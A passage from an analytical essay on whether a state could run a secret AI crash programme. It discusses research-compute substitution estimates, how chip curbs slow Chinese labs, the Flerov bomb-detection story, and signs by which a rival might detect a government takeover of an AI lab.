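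The Chinese result is the least certain. If the Chinese government only wanted a strong model soon, it could accept a modest cluster, and the starting date would then depend on when its team was ready. If it wanted to overtake the American companies, getting enough chips would delay it for much longer.

### Whether researchers can replace computing power

The schedule treats people and chips as separate requirements, but a company can sometimes use more of one to make up for less of the other. Good researchers may find a method that needs less computation, or choose their experiments well enough to run fewer. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, usually written *σ*. If researchers become 1 per cent more expensive relative to computing, a company that wants the same amount of research at the lowest cost will increase its computing per researcher by *σ* per cent. The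 two are substitutes if *σ* is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. At 0, extra researchers are useless without extra computing.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this number for AI research. They assume that research effort *F* depends on research computing *K* and labour *L* as follows:

*F* = [*γK*<sup>(*σ*−1)/*σ*</sup> + (1 − *γ*)*L*<sup>(*σ*−1)/*σ*</sup>]<sup>*σ*/(*σ*−1)</sup>

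The weight *γ*, between 0 and 1, reflects how much computing matters relative to labour. (When *σ* is exactly 1, the formula becomes *K<sup>γ</sup>L*<sup>1−*γ*</sup>.) Suppose both inputs have equal weight, and a project with one unit of each increases its researchers tenfold without buying any chips. Its research effort rises to about 4.6 times its old level if *σ* is 2.58, but to only 1.8 times if *σ* is 0.5. With *σ* at 0.5, no number of researchers could more than double it.

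Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. They used two methods to examine how the ratio of computing to staff changed as wages rose relative to the price of computing, and the two methods gave opposite answers.

| What counts as the computing input | Estimate of *σ* | Standard error | Implication |
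|---|---|---|---|
| All research computing | 2.58 | 0.34 | Strong substitutes |
| The number of experiments near the size of the largest models | −0.10 | 0.18 | Near-perfect complements |

A negative *σ* is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The answers differ because computing became much cheaper while models became much larger. As the price of computing fell, companies bought far more of it per employee, which looks like substituting computing for people. But the cost of one experiment near the frontier rose faster than wages. If research depends on such experiments, companies were spending more on computing because they couldn't do the research without it.

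The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had to use total headcounts, fill in many wages from job advertisements and similar sources, and assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a very different estimate, that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research and development computing in 2024 on experiments and only 10 per cent on final training runs. Using the wrong ratio could alter the trend only if the true ratio changed over the years, and Whitfill and Wu warn that such a change might make their second estimate badly wrong.

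They report that all their checks gave similar results, but one check weakens the case for substitution. When they calculated the price of computing differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just on the complements side of 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu helped to write, calls the findings inconclusive.

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume that only experimental computing improves algorithms. In their model, if computing grows half as fast, so does the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. Using OpenAI's spending projections, they find that systems able to succeed at month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. They call the assumption contestable. When they add researchers to the model in an appendix, the proportional slowdown holds only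 if growth in staff numbers slows along with growth in computing.

Companies' spending and hiring are indirect evidence that they need both researchers and chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites estimates that researchers' pay was about a third of the cost of developing models, and that total staff at leading laboratories grew two- or threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. The total stock of AI chips has been growing 3.3-fold a year. Companies would be unlikely to expand their staff so fast if they believed that only chips were holding them back.

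All of this matters less for the starting date than for later progress, because a large run can't start without both a cluster and people who can program it. Substitution affects the starting date mainly by changing how large the cluster has to be. If *σ* is high, a strong Chinese team might be able to reach the frontier with the chips already in the country, which would cut the chip delay in the schedule from twelve months towards three.

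### Companies short of chips and companies short of the right people

Chinese developers clearly think they are short of chips. In November 2026, sources told Reuters that Moonshot expected to go twelve months or more between major releases, instead of six, if it lost all access to overseas computing. The Business Times carried the story as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, which adds that the computing available inside China could not make up the difference. Moonshot's next flagship model might slip to mid-2027. Zhipu's was already late, and the new rule could delay it until early 2027 or beyond.

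Larger companies have given similar accounts. Tencent said its next model would be late, and Alibaba expected slower cloud growth before a recovery in 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). Bob Chen, a Shanghai investor, said in The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* that the new rule and American companies' measures against distillation amounted to a "total lockdown" in the short term. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible lag at up to nine months.

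Moonshot's forecast is useful because it describes the same researchers with fewer chips. If its releases do slow down that much, a shortage of staff can't be the reason. But it is only a forecast, from anonymous sources at a company that would benefit if Washington relaxed the rule. American safeguards against distillation are also slowing Chinese companies. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that these safeguards would affect smaller updates first, while limits on rented computing would hit the large training runs behind flagship models. Moonshot rents its computers and prefers overseas suppliers, so it is more exposed to those limits than a state project that could take chips from every company in the country.

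American companies with plenty of chips have had the opposite problem. Meta fell well behind with Llama 4. Microsoft took 17 months to release its first large in-house model, though it had less reason to hurry. Epoch AI thinks xAI probably used computation inefficiently for Grok 3 and Grok 4.

These cases fit the idea that people and chips are complements over short periods. A shortage of chips holds some companies back, while those with plenty can still be limited by their teams or by poor decisions. A missing team may be quicker to fix than a chip shortage. Meta recovered in nine months by paying for new staff, whereas Epoch AI doubts that Chinese companies will narrow the computing gap much in two or three years. But Meta could do this because it hired from a pool of experienced people in its own country, and a state without such a pool could not count on matching it.

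### How a Soviet lieutenant noticed the bomb project

A few hundred researchers changing jobs are much harder for a rival to detect than a data centre, which can be photographed from space. In the best-known case of someone detecting such a change from a distance, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed in 1942 that American and British physicists had stopped publishing.

In 1940 Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without any neutron hitting them. After the German invasion, Flerov joined the armed forces and trained as an engineer for work on bombers. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he got hold of recent foreign journals and found that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared, although fission had been one of the busiest subjects in physics before the war. He concluded that foreign scientists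 were working on a weapon and that their governments had made the work secret.

He was right. American physicists had begun to withhold papers on fission in 1940 to keep the results from Germany, but the absence of papers revealed that they were hiding something.

Flerov wrote to his former supervisor, Igor Kurchatov, with pages of calculations and a sketch of a bomb. When Kurchatov did not reply, Flerov wrote to Stalin, warning that once the West had a bomb "there will be no time to decide who was guilty" of abandoning the work at home. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter. According to the Wilson Center Digital Archive, Stalin started a small programme in late 1942 and early 1943, prompted by his own scientists and by intelligence reports of the Anglo-American project. In 1943 the government recalled Flerov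 from military service to work on it.

Flerov's inference was correct, but it probably did not persuade the government by itself. Spies provided direct evidence, and the absence of papers was consistent with it. Flerov also had the unusual advantage of knowing the subject well enough to notice that papers were missing.

### Signs that researchers are moving

AI companies already publish much less than physicists did in 1939, so silence is weaker evidence of a secret project today. The strength of any sign depends on how much more likely it is if a project exists than if it doesn't. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a project has begun. A sign that is three times as likely with a project as without one raises that chance to about 14 per cent, and one that is ten times as likely raises it to about 34 per cent. Even a dramatic sign leaves the chance at 5 per cent if it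 is equally likely either way.

Missing names might be a better sign than missing papers. If 50 experienced people disappeared from the contributor lists in several Chinese companies' next technical reports and did not turn up at competitors, a rival would have reason to look more closely. But the rival would have to wait for those reports, and companies sometimes stop naming contributors.

Departures are easy to see in the United States, where many researchers announce a new job online. A single departure means little, since researchers often change employers. But if 60 people left each of five companies within a few months and none said where they were going, journalists would soon ask why.

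China's travel bans are now a weak sign of a state project because Beijing has restricted many AI researchers who still work for private companies. The bans were less common in 2024, when a rival who saw officials collecting passports might have suspected such a project. A sudden extension of the bans to junior systems and data engineers would be a stronger sign, as would researchers cancelling trips that officials had already approved.

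Chip restrictions now give Moonshot, Zhipu and Tencent a public explanation for late models. Such delays might once have suggested that a company had lost staff to the state, so the restrictions could unintentionally hide a transfer of their researchers.

Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance with a ban on AI research, eight of them aimed at secret projects. He judges that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably work best. He suggests offering whistleblowers anonymous channels, rewards, and asylum that extends to their families. He models the rewards on an American programme for reporting financial fraud, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Agencies could also follow payments to detect hiring or chip rentals, and interview people close to the researchers. His ranking is an informal judgement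 of costs and benefits, and nobody has tested these methods on an AI project.

Several of Scher's methods also need an international agreement. Without one, a government has no right to interview another country's researchers or search its laboratories, so it would depend on spies, public information and people who come forward. The chance that someone comes forward grows with time and the size of the team. In an invented example where each of 300 people independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance each month of telling a foreign government, the chance of at least one report is 26 per cent after one month and 78 per cent after five. A project that recruited only strong supporters and watched them closely would leak less.

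### Why a takeover might show so little

A lab takeover could avoid most of these signs. The researchers would keep their desks, homes and colleagues, and their payslips might still name the same employer. The company would already have been using its cluster for large training runs, so its power use might not change. Scher points out that chips and data centres are the only input to AI research with a notable physical footprint, and in a takeover they would already be in place.

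Some signs would remain. Customers might lose access to computing, public releases might stop, and new background checks might force some foreign staff out of their jobs. Employees who objected could resign and talk to journalists, as some did over Google's Pentagon contract. None of this would necessarily reveal a crash programme, because companies also delay models over safety problems and tighten security against ordinary spies.

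How much a rival learned would depend heavily on how the government gained control. A law to nationalise Anthropic would require months of public debate, and a rival would learn far more from that debate than from any satellite. A classified contract could begin with a few signatures. If the company were publicly traded, it might have to tell investors about such a large change in its business, though it could leave out classified details. In China, a private instruction to a founder might leave no public record.

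On the central estimates, a rival that learned of an American takeover on the first day would have about five months before the first serious training run began, and another four to six before the project had a near-frontier model. A rival that noticed only when that run began would have only the four to six months. Breakout might take longer, because a near-frontier model may not be decisive, but the extra work would happen in the same offices and on the same computers, where outsiders would find it just as hard to see.
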